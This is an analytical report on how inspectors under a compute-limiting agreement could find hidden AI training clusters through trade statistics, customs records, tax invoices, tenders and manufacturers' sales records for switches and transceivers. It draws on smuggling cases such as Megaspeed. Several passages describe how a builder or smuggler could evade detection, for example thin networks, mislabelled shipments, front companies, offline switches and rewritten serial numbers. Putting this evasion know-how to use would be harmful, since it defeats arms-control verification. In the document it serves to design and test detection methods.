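A three-tier cluster of 16,384 accelerators has 98,304 link ends, which require 49,152 twin-port modules. At $385 each, the modules cost about $18.9 million. Using single-port modules in the servers would raise this to $22 million, and using copper for the lowest links would reduce it to $12.6 million. The price per module is less certain than the number of modules, and if it were twice as high, the total would be $38 million.

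Malaysia, which imports $260 million a month from China, can represent a country with a large data-centre industry. For a country with almost none, $1 million a month is a generous assumption. If 150 countries had shared the remaining $386 million equally, each would have bought $2.6 million, but a few large buyers probably account for most of it.

| | Malaysia | Country with almost no data centres |
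|---|---|---|
| Normal monthly imports from China | $260 million | $1 million (assumed) |
| Increase if all modules arrive in one month | 7% | 1,890% |
| Monthly increase if deliveries take a year | 0.6% | 158% |

In Malaysia, the order would be indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations in imports, even if it all arrived at once. In the small country, it would more than double monthly imports for a year.

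The same calculation gives the smallest cluster an analyst could notice. Let M be normal monthly imports, f the smallest relative increase that stands out, p the price of a module and m the number of modules per accelerator. If all the modules arrive in one month, the smallest noticeable cluster has

N = f × M / (p × m) accelerators.

If a 20 percent increase in imports stands out in Malaysia, the smallest noticeable cluster there has about 45,000 accelerators. If imports have to double to stand out in the small country, the smallest noticeable cluster there has about 870. These values of f are guesses, and an analyst should replace them with estimates based on how much each import series has fluctuated in the past.

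A builder who wants to avoid attention can use a network with fewer links. With 0.6 link ends per accelerator, as in DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer cluster, 16,384 accelerators need only about 4,900 modules, worth $1.9 million. Spread over a year, these would add 16 percent to the small country's monthly imports, which could easily pass for normal variation. Even a clear jump might have an innocent cause, such as a telephone company upgrading its network or the construction of a first commercial data centre.

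The servers cost far more than the modules. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that customs officers seized 30 servers worth about $12.2 million, or $407,000 each. If each held eight accelerators, a cluster of 16,384 accelerators would need 2,048 servers, worth $833 million. That is 44 times the value of the modules and nearly half of Taiwan's record computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025. A cluster's networking equipment is therefore much harder to detect in aggregate trade data than its servers.

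The transceiver modules could still be useful evidence if the buyer hides the servers better. The traders in the Malaysian case declared the servers as electric components, so the servers would have been missing from the figures for computers. Malaysia requires permits to re-export advanced AI chips of American origin, which gives smugglers a reason to mislabel servers. They have less reason to mislabel transceivers, at least until an agreement gives inspectors a reason to look for them.

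### What the totals miss

Trade statistics don't include equipment that never crosses a border. For China, this is the most serious gap in the statistics, because Chinese companies make transceivers in enormous numbers. 王 puts the peak domestic capacity of one of them, Huagong Tech, at a million modules a month. The 49,152 modules for the example cluster would take about 5 percent of one month's capacity.

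Statistical offices usually leave goods in transit out of import figures, and some also leave out goods in free-trade zones until they enter the domestic market. The Malaysian officers found the 30 servers in a free-trade zone at an airport, on their way from one Asian country to another. An exporter that doesn't know the final destination may record only the stop in between. Comparing a hub's imports with its exports can show how much leaves again, but only if importers and exporters both use the correct codes.

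Modules can also arrive inside other equipment. A transceiver already installed in a switch normally counts as part of the switch, and a network card inside a server counts as part of the server. Co-packaged optics will make this more common. An analyst who sees few transceiver imports should also check the value and unit value of switches and servers.

Statistical offices sometimes withhold figures to protect commercial secrets. If only one company imports a product, the national total reveals its business to competitors. The American committee that creates new lines in the trade statistics first checks that there is enough trade and that publication raises no disclosure concerns. A cluster would stand out most in a small country with one buyer of fast transceivers, but the statistical office there also has the best reason to withhold the figure. Exporting countries' figures may still be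 available, unless they too come from a single company. An agreement could require governments to give verifiers the unpublished figures in confidence.

Older purchases are hard to interpret even when the records are complete. China exported at least $8.8 billion of transceivers between January 2024 and October 2025, according to 王's monthly averages. The modules for the example cluster would be about 0.2 percent of that. A government that expected an agreement could have bought them during the boom and stored them, and its imports after the agreement would look normal. Analysts can search old figures for countries that bought more than their known data centres needed, but they can't tell a hidden stock from modules that have been in use for years or been sent on to another country.

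### Single clusters and national build-ups

For countries with large technology industries, trade statistics mainly show the overall pace of construction. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort ten-digit American import codes by whether AI infrastructure needs the products. He found that AI-related goods made up 23 percent of American imports in 2025 and had grown 73 percent since 2023, while other imports had grown 3 percent. This category includes cooling, power and networking equipment as well as chips, but the imports for a single cluster are too small to stand out in the total.

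Waugh's total may also count some goods more than once. The Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips* names Mexico as a major source of networking equipment and reports his view that some supply chains cross the Mexican border several times. Parts that leave the United States and return in a finished machine count as imports again, so rising trade can overstate how much equipment is in the country.

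China's imports show a comparable build-up. In the first ten months of 2026, imports of computer equipment and parts rose 135.7 percent and chip imports rose 65.1 percent, according to *陸貿易順差又站上兆美元 與外貿夥伴緊張關係恐加劇* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Higher prices explain part of the increase. Under an agreement that limited computing power, growth on this scale would be a reason to ask how many data centres the country had declared, but it would not show whether one of its bitcoin mines was really a training cluster.

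National trade totals can reveal a cluster only where normal trade is small, the cluster needs thousands of imported modules, and exporters report the destination correctly. A small country that let another state build a hidden cluster there would meet these conditions. If its recorded imports of fast modules suddenly rose from $1 million to $20 million a month, inspectors would have good reason to ask for the individual shipment records.

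## Shipment records, tax invoices and tenders

Shipment records can show who bought the goods, which monthly import totals can't. A typical customs record gives the date, sender, receiver, tariff code, quantity, weight, declared value and a short description of one consignment. Some also name the port, the carrier or the freight forwarder (a firm that arranges transport for others). The description matters most to an inspector, because any model number in it can distinguish a data-centre switch from the home routers that share its tariff code.

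### Which records are open

Customs authorities everywhere collect this information, but many keep it confidential. Companies such as ImportGenius and Big Trade Data sell access to the records they can get, including those of Malaysia and Indonesia. Investigators have also used records from Vietnam and India. The United States releases the cargo lists of arriving ships, though companies can ask to have their names withheld. It doesn't release the cargo lists of aircraft, which is a large gap because fast electronics are light and expensive and often travel by air. China, Taiwan, Singapore, Japan, South Korea and the European Union generally don't release records that name companies.

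Trade between two countries whose shipment records aren't for sale can still be traced if the goods pass through a country whose records are. In 2024 C4ADS, an American non-profit that traces illicit trade networks, found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers with restricted Nvidia chips from Taiwan and had sent similar servers to a recipient in Beijing. Neither Taiwan's nor China's records are for sale, so a direct shipment would not have shown up in purchased data.

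Purchases within a country leave other records:

| Record | What it contains | Who can read it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customs record | Sender, receiver, goods, quantity, value | Database customers, for some countries | Domestic sales, closed countries |
| US ship's cargo list | Sender, receiver, goods, weight | Anyone | Air freight, withheld names |
| Public tender | Buyer, specifications, often the supplier and price | Anyone who finds the notice | Private buyers, secret purchases |
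| Tax invoice | Seller, buyer, goods, quantity, price | The tax office and the two parties | Sales off the books |
| Financing record | Borrower, lender, equipment used as security | Depends on the country | Equipment bought without a loan |

An agreement could give inspectors access to more of these records. Tax invoices would be especially valuable in China, because a buyer there can get transceivers from a domestic factory without creating a customs record.

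### From a product name to a building

An analyst begins by choosing search terms. "800G" is a poor one because it can mean 800 gigabits per second or 800 grams. OSFP, the name of a common housing for fast transceivers, works better, and part numbers are better still. Nvidia's part numbers begin with MQM9700 for its Quantum-2 InfiniBand switch, MMA4Z00 for a widely used twin-port transceiver and MCX75310 for a 400 Gb/s network card. Other manufacturers use their own numbers, so the list of search terms has to be long. It should also include the local words for "optical module".

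The search produces a list of recipients. The analyst looks them up in company registers and groups those that share owners, directors, addresses or telephone numbers, because one buyer may order through several companies. The analyst then compares what each group bought with the business it claims to run. A company that says it mines bitcoin, for example, should not be buying 400 Gb/s switches.

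All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) follows this procedure for accelerators, without inside information. The investigators found six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, together worth $642,060. Two of the shipments, of 8 and 16 A100s, went from the Vietnamese company Etron to Elb International in Hong Kong. A trade association linked Etron to a website that belonged to a Chinese electronics group, and a press article identified Elb as the group's purchasing arm.

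The Malaysian part of the inquiry made less progress. A freight forwarder had sent two consignments to China in early 2025, one described as "Geforce graphics NVIDIA H100". No such product exists, as GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards. The false description made the shipment look suspicious, but the forwarder's name hid the real supplier. The investigators couldn't find the Chinese receiver either, only its address in a technology district of Chengdu. They suggest that a Huawei computing centre there could have benefited, but this is little more than a guess, because many companies share the district.

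Declared quantities can also be misleading. The other Malaysian consignment was an "A100 GPU baseboard". All Eyes on Wagner treats this as a single accelerator card, but a baseboard normally carries four or eight accelerators, so an analyst who counts items can undercount accelerators by a factor of eight. Transceivers can be undercounted in a similar way when a seller packs hundreds into a box and declares one item.

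### Fifty shipments and one switch

The widest published search of this kind is by C4ADS (2026), which found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or an average of $268,000 each. At $407,000 per server, the price in the Malaysian seizure, that would buy 33 servers with about 260 accelerators. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume because it counted only chips explicitly listed in the documents. The shipments it found do seem to be a tiny part of the total, since Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the documented cases alone at nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents.

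C4ADS also searched Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026. It found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. The chips were often part of large orders with many products from several vendors, and the sellers were often regional firms without a licence to sell Nvidia products.

One of these orders is the only case here that was flagged because of its networking equipment. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists a contract for a Quantum-2 QM9700 switch, a Dell storage system and a Huawei server for a hospital AI platform at Peking University's Health Science Centre. The contract names no Nvidia accelerator. C4ADS included the order because the switch itself is subject to American export controls.

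The QM9700 has 64 ports of 400 Gb/s, far more than a single server needs. An inspector who saw this order would have good reason to ask what else the switch was for. It could have a harmless use, such as connecting the server to storage or leaving room for more servers later, and the hospital had openly described the purchase as an AI platform. The case shows that a switch can appear in a public record under its full model name, but not that anyone has found a hidden cluster that way.

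The other published tender searches also focused on accelerators and servers. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for WireScreen, a company that maps Chinese corporate ownership, and traced 374 companies that bought, sold or passed on equipment. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, about 500 of the records document attempts by military units to get Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* describes a smaller search by Reuters, which found four universities that had bought servers with restricted chips. The Harbin Institute of Technology bought one of these servers, with eight A100s, in July 2025.

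Some of the military documents gave only specifications, which can identify a product just as well as its name. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, while Live in the Future gives 64 GB for the Ascend 910B, a Chinese alternative. A tender that requires 141 GB per accelerator therefore points to the H200. The same approach could work for networking equipment, since few products match a request for a 64-port InfiniBand switch at 400 Gb/s.

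A buyer can avoid leaving a record of an equipment purchase by ordering a service instead. One procurement in Exovera's *China's Procurement of Restricted NVIDIA AI Chips* is a 24-month service agreement under which the supplier may own all the equipment. Costello also found American accelerators inside servers listed as "domestic" in the records.

Purchasing rules and habits can evidently lead buyers to publish tenders even when they have good reasons for discretion. Chinese military bodies, for example, have published notices for banned chips. In January 2025 a logistics department of the Central Military Commission announced that it wanted a server with eight H100s and insisted on "genuine licensed products". A government that hides a cluster can still choose not to advertise for its parts, so inspectors shouldn't rely on tenders, but searching them takes little effort.

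### Megaspeed

The largest case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia accelerators from data centres in Southeast Asia. In Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, Bloomberg's reporters counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware with 136,000 GPUs between the company's launch in 2023 and November 2025. More than half of the GPUs were Blackwells, then Nvidia's newest generation. Big Trade Data had compiled the records, according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*.

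The reporters then compared these imports with other counts. According to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), Nvidia had told American officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, and its count was 50,000 too low. If that shortfall is measured against the 136,000 imported chips, Nvidia had accounted for about 86,000. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times adds that Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells at Megaspeed's data centres, although Megaspeed had imported more than 68,000.

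At 10 MW per 10,000 H100-equivalents, 136,000 accelerators need at least 136 MW, and probably much more, since a Blackwell draws more power than an H100. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026) reports that one data-centre operator had set aside 68.4 MW for Megaspeed, which would cover half of that at most. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that American officials noticed a similar gap between the imports and the sites Megaspeed had disclosed.

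Such gaps don't prove that the chips went to China. Nvidia says it later found the missing hardware in other warehouses, though it didn't say how many chips were there. But two of the eight operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they had no Megaspeed equipment. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It rents capacity to Alibaba, and Thairath Online explains that American rules allowed this as long as the chips stayed outside China. In November 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges against the company. The United States put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist later that month.

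In one case, customs records exposed imports that company statements had missed. Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips, worth $787 million, that November. The New York Times also found shipping records of more than $800 million of hardware reaching Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm* reports that most of it was listed as containing Blackwells.

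These accounts of the case count chips, servers and dollars but don't mention switches, network cards or transceivers. The network equipment could have helped answer the main question, whether the chips were running in Southeast Asia at all. In Cisco's reference design for GB300 racks, each accelerator needs 2.5 transceiver modules, so 17,544 accelerators need about 43,900. At $385 each, the modules would cost $16.9 million, or 2 percent of the value of the chips.

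If Megaspeed or its landlords had bought tens of thousands of modules, the chips were probably in use. The chips may have been in storage or on their way to another country if nobody had bought that many, so in a diversion case the absence of a network can be more suspicious than its presence. Investigators can draw this inference only if they can also see what the landlords and customers bought. Malaysia imports so many modules that investigators would have to search by company name.

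### Serial numbers and loans

The records for the Gigabyte rack that turned up in Shanghai were more precise. Bloomberg identified its chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents, and Gigabyte matched the numbers to its own deliveries, The Rakyat Post reports. Loan documents connected the rack to the data centre in Shanghai.

A serial number is much stronger evidence than a product name because it identifies one machine. Loan records are a good place to find them, since lenders want to know exactly what they can seize. The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer* mentions Chinese central bank records that list up to $270 million of AI equipment as loan collateral, much of it at the same data centre.

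Switches and transceivers also have serial numbers, but a bank has little reason to list a $385 module by number when the servers beside it cost a thousand times as much. Network parts are more likely to appear in such documents as one line with a total value, if at all.

### Sharetronic's invoices

Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, also came to attention through its borrowing. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* reports that the company offered servers as security for bank loans and gave a credit agency redacted invoices. Bloomberg found matching invoice records from China's tax administration for the $92 million sale of 276 Super Micro and 32 Dell servers to a subsidiary in Shenzhen in May and June 2025.

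Most of the documents described the servers only in general terms, so the case depends on two invoices that gave the exact models. Neither invoice listed the chips inside, so the reporters looked up which chips each model supports. The Super Micro server takes H100s or H200s, while the Dell server can also hold Nvidia's weaker H20 or accelerators from AMD and Intel. All of these were under American export controls at the time. Sharetronic says it acquired its equipment legally, and Dell says it has no record of the sales.

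The sale took place inside China, so it would not have appeared in customs records. An inspector with access to tax invoices could search them for domestic sales of fast transceivers.

The article mentions no networking equipment. The 308 servers hold eight accelerators each, or 2,464 in total. Connecting them all in a single network would take roughly 4,900 to 7,400 twin-port modules, worth $1.9 million to $2.8 million. The servers alone don't show whether they were meant for resale or for training a large model. Finding the modules on the subsidiary's invoices would have answered that question, because training a large model requires connecting the servers and reselling them to many customers doesn't.

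### What the cases mean for the claim

Investigators found all these purchases through accelerators or servers, except for the Peking University switch. The cases therefore neither support nor refute the idea that the network is the hardest part of a cluster to hide. Reporters and researchers searched for Nvidia's chips because the export controls mainly target those chips, so they were unlikely to find networking equipment.

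These cases also differ from that of a hidden training cluster. Smugglers want to move chips across a border and sell them, and the buyers in the tenders mostly used their own names. Nobody in these cases passed off a data center as a bitcoin mine. A government building a secret cluster would probably take more care with its paperwork than a university ordering a server for a container terminal.

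A practical next step would be to repeat the searches with switches and transceivers as the search terms. Database companies already sell the records, so an analyst could test the method on known clusters. If a search for a declared cluster of 10,000 accelerators doesn't find a large part of its network equipment, the same search is unlikely to work on a secret cluster.

### Why records fail

A false description is the simplest way to defeat a search. PC Gamer's *The US gov shut down a $160 million smuggling operation* describes a case in which the defendants allegedly replaced the labels on Nvidia GPUs with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and declared the goods as generic computer parts. A search for Nvidia's products would have missed those shipments, though a search for unknown brands with very high prices might have found them.

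A sender may not need to lie to hide fast transceivers, because "optical module" accurately describes both a slow part for a telephone exchange and a fast one for an AI cluster. An analyst then has only the price and weight to go by, and the sender can understate the price.

Intermediaries hide who will use the goods. Hao Global, an American company, agreed to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s from Lenovo for around $160 million. Lenovo believed this was an ordinary domestic sale, and told The Wire China that the customer had falsified its identity and paperwork. A record of the sale would have listed an American buyer and an American seller, with nothing to connect either to China.

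Sometimes the intermediary itself is a clue. World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that Megaspeed got most of its early chips from the American branch of a Chinese company already under sanctions. Analysts can also look for shared details that a buyer forgot to change. WireScreen's *Deep Learning* (2026) examines 54 procurement records linked to Tsinghua University and connects the suppliers through their owners, managers and shared identifiers. This method works best where company registers are open. Analysts will find far fewer links if an owner hires a stranger as director and rents a new address.

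Equipment may also be shipped to a country whose authorities can't or won't trace it. Malaysia's government admitted in November 2026 that, despite its permit rule, it has no specific law to stop physical re-exports of AI chips. The country's trade minister asked Nvidia to identify its Malaysian customers. A government that doesn't know who owns the accelerators in its territory is unlikely to know who owns the transceivers.

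Inspectors who find nothing should therefore ask how much the search could have found. An empty result is informative for a company in Indonesia, where customs records are for sale, but means almost nothing for a company in China or Taiwan unless the government has given inspectors access to its records.

### Machine learning on customs data

No one can read millions of shipment records by hand, and customs authorities already use software to choose which consignments to open. The best published results are for detecting fraud by importers who understate the value of goods to pay less duty.

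Kim, Tsai and colleagues (2020) developed a model for this purpose, called DATE, with the Nigeria Customs Service and the World Customs Organization. It learns from past declarations that officers have marked as honest or fraudulent. Decision trees first find informative combinations of features, such as a low price per kilogram together with a certain type of product. A neural network then learns how much weight to give each combination for a given importer and tariff code. For every new declaration, DATE predicts both the chance of fraud and the extra duty that an inspection would bring in, and officers open the highest-ranked consignments.

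In the test data, 2.24 percent of declarations were fraudulent. When officers inspect only the top 1 percent of DATE's ranking, 92.7 percent of the inspected declarations are fraudulent. Out of 100,000 declarations, officers would inspect 1,000 and catch 927 of the 2,240 fraudulent ones, or 41 percent, whereas 1,000 random inspections would catch about 22. Inspecting the top 1 percent recovers 49.3 percent of the lost revenue.

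Hidden clusters are far rarer than customs fraud, and that alone would make a much larger share of alarms false. In the example, DATE wrongly flags 73 of 97,760 honest declarations, or 0.075 percent. Suppose that a million consignments of networking equipment include 50 for a hidden cluster, and that a model detects them as well as DATE detects fraud. It would correctly flag about 21 of them, along with some 750 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in 37 would be real.

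That might still be useful. Inspectors could check 770 alarms on paper, and if several pointed to the same receiver, they would soon have a suspect. Getting a model that good would be hard, though. DATE had five years of customs data with thousands of known frauds, but there is no public list of secret training clusters. Cases of chip smuggling could serve as substitutes, but a model trained on them would learn to recognise smugglers rather than secret clusters.

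It is also harder to check whether an alarm was right. An officer can open an undervalued consignment, see what is inside and correct the declaration. Opening a box of transceivers doesn't show whether they are for a commercial cloud or a secret cluster, so somebody has to visit the site. The model would get few corrections, and they would arrive late.

A model that gets no new information also becomes outdated as trade changes. In a later study with customs data from three African countries, Kim and colleagues found that using some inspections on consignments the model is unsure about catches less fraud at first but more in the long run. A government that hides a cluster will change its methods on purpose, which is harder to handle than ordinary changes in trade.

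Anomaly detection doesn't need past examples. The software learns what normal purchases look like and flags whatever differs, such as an aluminium company's first order for InfiniBand switches. But companies often make new kinds of purchases, and a careful buyer can order through a cloud company that routinely buys such equipment.

A more promising approach would train a model on the purchases of the hundreds of declared data centres, since those of secret clusters are unknown. The model could learn the proportions and order in which companies building clusters buy switches, transceivers, fibre, power equipment and cooling. Inspectors would then look for companies that follow this pattern but claim to be something other than a data centre. Network parts would help to distinguish them because a factory may also need transformers and pumps, but hardly ever needs thousands of 400 Gb/s modules.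 Nobody appears to have published a test of this approach on real shipment records, and a buyer who knew about it could spread the purchases over several companies and years.

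## What manufacturers and suppliers know

A buyer who spreads an order over several companies and years is hard to spot in customs records, but the parts still come from a fairly small number of manufacturers. These manufacturers know how much they made and who bought it, including domestic buyers. An agreement could require them to share this information with inspectors.

### Records from the day of sale

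The seller of a switch normally keeps a record of the order, the payment, the delivery address and the serial number of each unit. A buyer can't avoid creating these records, though a false name or the address of a rented warehouse makes them less useful. If the manufacturer sells through a distributor, it may not know who the customer is, in which case inspectors have to ask the distributor.

Network cards are harder to trace. Each port has a unique hardware address from the factory, but many cards go to server makers, which install them and sell the finished servers. The card's manufacturer then knows only which server maker bought the card, so inspectors need both companies' records to trace it to a building.

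A transceiver has a serial number on its label and in its memory, where the switch can read it. Large cloud companies can buy transceivers by the thousand from the manufacturer, while smaller customers often get them from a switch maker. Some switch makers put their own brand on transceivers that other companies make. The manufacturer may then know the serial numbers but not who the final customers are.

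### Records from later use

Other records exist only if the buyer contacts the seller or connects the equipment to the internet:

| Equipment | Records from the sale | Records from later use |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Order, delivery address, serial number, software licences sold with it | Licence activation, software downloads, support requests, warranty claims, automatic status reports |
| Network card | Order and hardware address, often under the server maker's name | Support requests, warranty claims |
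| Transceiver | Order, serial number or batch | Warranty claims, lists of modules in a switch's diagnostic file |

Transceivers leave the fewest records after the sale. Cignal AI (2026) points out that they have no external management connection, unlike the telecom equipment that Huawei supplied to American networks. According to ChinaTalk, a transceiver can't send data anywhere on its own, so it can't report its location to the manufacturer. The switch can do so indirectly, because the diagnostic file that a customer sends with a support request often lists the transceivers plugged into the switch.

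The operator of a secret cluster would not send such a file. The switches can run without an internet connection, and some models work with SONiC, an open-source operating system that needs no licence from the switch maker. Links fail daily in a large cluster, but an operator who buys enough spares at the start can avoid warranty claims.

A lack of records after the sale could be a clue. Inspectors could ask switch makers which customers bought hundreds of fast switches and then never activated a licence, downloaded an update or returned a broken unit. Some would be large cloud companies that do their own maintenance, which should be easy to rule out.

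Refusing to support smuggled equipment makes this kind of evidence scarcer. Nvidia told reporters that diverted products would get no "service, support, or updates", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*. American law also prohibits companies from servicing a product they know was exported illegally. The policy makes smuggled equipment less attractive, but it also gives its owners another reason not to contact the manufacturer.

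### Who would have to cooperate

Chinese companies made about two thirds of the optical transceivers shipped worldwide in 2025 and earned about 60 percent of the revenue from data communication transceivers. Kwon (2026) reports these figures from the market research firm Counterpoint in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'*. The largest suppliers are Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink. Their American competitors Coherent and Lumentum lack the capacity to replace them, according to a think-tank report cited in Reuters' *Microsoft presses Trump admin to scuttle ban on Chinese data center tech* (2026). Two networking vendors said the same in Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*.

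Cignal AI reports that the high-end lasers in optical modules come largely from outside China, whereas packaging, substrates and passive components do not. It adds that China's controls on rare-earth exports could cut off the processes that use indium phosphide, which the lasers are made from. Neither Chinese nor foreign companies can make modules in today's quantities without supplies from the other.

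| Part | Main suppliers | Governments whose help inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Transceivers | Innolight, Eoptolink, Coherent, Lumentum | China and the United States |
| High-end lasers | Lumentum, Coherent and others, mostly outside China | Mainly the United States and its allies |
| Indium phosphide and passive optical parts | Many suppliers, with China in a strong position | Mainly China |
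| Switch chips | Broadcom, Nvidia, Huawei | The United States and China |
| Switches | Nvidia, Arista, Cisco, Huawei, contract manufacturers | The United States, China and Taiwan |

Accelerators and their memory come from fewer factories than networking equipment does. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the main chips for most leading accelerators outside China, including Nvidia's. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside these chips. The governments of Taiwan and South Korea could therefore give inspectors access to most of the world's production, apart from what China makes for itself.

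Transceivers have no comparable bottleneck. The two-thirds share that Counterpoint reports is split among many Chinese companies, and modules from different manufacturers are largely interchangeable because they follow common standards. If even one manufacturer stays out of an agreement, anyone hiding a cluster can buy from it. Switch chips may be a better place to start because their market is more concentrated.

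### Comparing production with deliveries

If the manufacturers do cooperate, inspectors can look for missing equipment by adding up what should exist. Let S₀ be the stock at the start of the year, P the year's production, D the deliveries to known sites, W the scrapped units and S₁ the stock at the end. The unexplained remainder is

U = S₀ + P − D − W − S₁.

If all the figures are right and every module went to a known site, U is zero. In practice it never will be, because staff miscount boxes, customers return faulty units, and a module's maker and seller may both report it.

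Manufacturers shipped nearly 20 million modules in the first quarter of 2026, or about 80 million a year at that rate. A three-tier cluster of 16,384 accelerators needs 49,152 twin-port modules, which is 0.06 percent of a year's shipments. To be fairly confident that a remainder that large isn't an error, inspectors would need to keep the total error to about half that, or 0.03 percent. For a thin network like DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer, with about 4,900 modules, the limit would be 0.003 percent.

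A worldwide total of modules can show that a great deal of equipment is missing, but it can't reveal one cluster, because no industry is likely to keep such exact accounts of a part that costs a few hundred dollars. An error of 1 percent would be 800,000 modules, enough for about 267,000 accelerators. If a manufacturer with 5 percent of the market refused to take part, the gap would grow to 4 million modules, enough for 1.3 million accelerators.

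The comparison works much better for individual customers. Suppose a company received 100,000 modules and its declared sites contain only 50,000. Even if the count is wrong by 5 percent, the gap is obvious. To avoid such a gap, someone hiding modules would try to take them from a very large customer. Reuters reports that some data centres need millions of transceivers. In a data centre with 2 million, a hidden cluster's 49,152 modules would be only about 2.5 percent of the total, and the operator could describe them as spares and breakage.

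Serial numbers let inspectors check a random sample of modules. Suppose that 1 percent of modules normally go missing or can't be found on the day of an inspection. If inspectors ask to see 2,000 modules chosen at random from the manufacturer's list, about 20 will be missing if the operator has diverted none. If the operator has diverted another 2.5 percent, about 70 will be missing, a difference far too large to be explained by chance. This check takes much less work than counting 2 million modules.

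An operator could still cheat by copying serial numbers, because a module's memory is rewritable. Sellers of third-party modules routinely program this memory so that another company's switches accept the modules. Inspectors would have to examine the hardware as well as the serial number, and choose the sample only after they arrive. They would also have to settle beforehand what counts as normal breakage, because the calculation depends on it.

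Switches are easier to account for because they cost more and the example cluster needs only 1,280 of them. Owners are also more likely to list switches individually in their asset registers.

### What sellers' own checks have achieved

American export controls already require sellers of accelerators to ask who their customers are. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) lists warning signs from official guidance, such as a seller being unable to find out where the customer will install the chips, or a data centre being unable to confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for them. Under the guidance, sellers should also look more closely at sites of 10 MW or more, roughly the size of a cluster with 10,000 H100-equivalents.

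These checks have stopped some orders. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes the case against three people who allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using false documents about buyers in Thailand. About 600 of the servers contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. Prosecutors say one company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed.

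Other buyers got past sellers' checks. In a Florida case, prosecutors say the defendants used a fake property company as a front to send 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. US prosecutors have also charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send its servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. Such cases can't show what share of false orders sellers catch, because successful smugglers rarely become known.

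Nvidia has since tightened its vetting. Tom's Hardware reports that in July 2026 the company created a form of whitelist for its customers and sent employees to their data centres at the urging of the White House. Visits are better than paperwork because a customer has to show the machines. But a customer could move equipment in for the visit and out afterwards, so the visitors should note serial numbers and come back without warning.

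The accuracy of sellers' records also depends on the honesty of the people who keep them. In the same month, Taiwanese authorities detained an Nvidia employee on suspicion of falsifying business documents, although they are not investigating Nvidia itself. Inspectors who rely on sellers' records should compare them with a document that the record keeper couldn't have changed, such as the freight company's delivery receipt.

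Governments can also ask for records after a sale. In the Megaspeed case, the US Commerce Department requested Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, a month before Nvidia stopped selling to the company, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Such a request works when investigators already suspect a particular company, but finding an unknown cluster would require access to all customers' records.

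### How export rules treat networking equipment

American export controls define accelerators by measures such as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider licences for China case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, such as Nvidia's H200 (BIS 2026).

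A rule from November 2026 also covers remote access. Exporters now need a licence if they know that accelerators will go to a data centre, in any country, that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 750 H100s). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers" that share work. BIS also expects exporters to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers.

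The rule covers advanced accelerators, computers that contain them, and related software and technology. An ordinary switch or transceiver contains no such chip, so the rule doesn't cover it. The rule therefore limits the computing power of linked data centres without controlling the equipment that links them, and sellers of that equipment don't have to collect the same information about where it goes.

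Some networking equipment falls under older controls. Entry 4A003.g of the American control list covers equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers over external links faster than 2 GB/s. A 400 Gb/s port runs at 50 GB/s, 25 times that threshold. This may be why C4ADS treats the QM9700 switch at Peking University as a controlled product. But the entry exempts certain network interfaces, and a general-use switch may not count as "specially designed" for this purpose.

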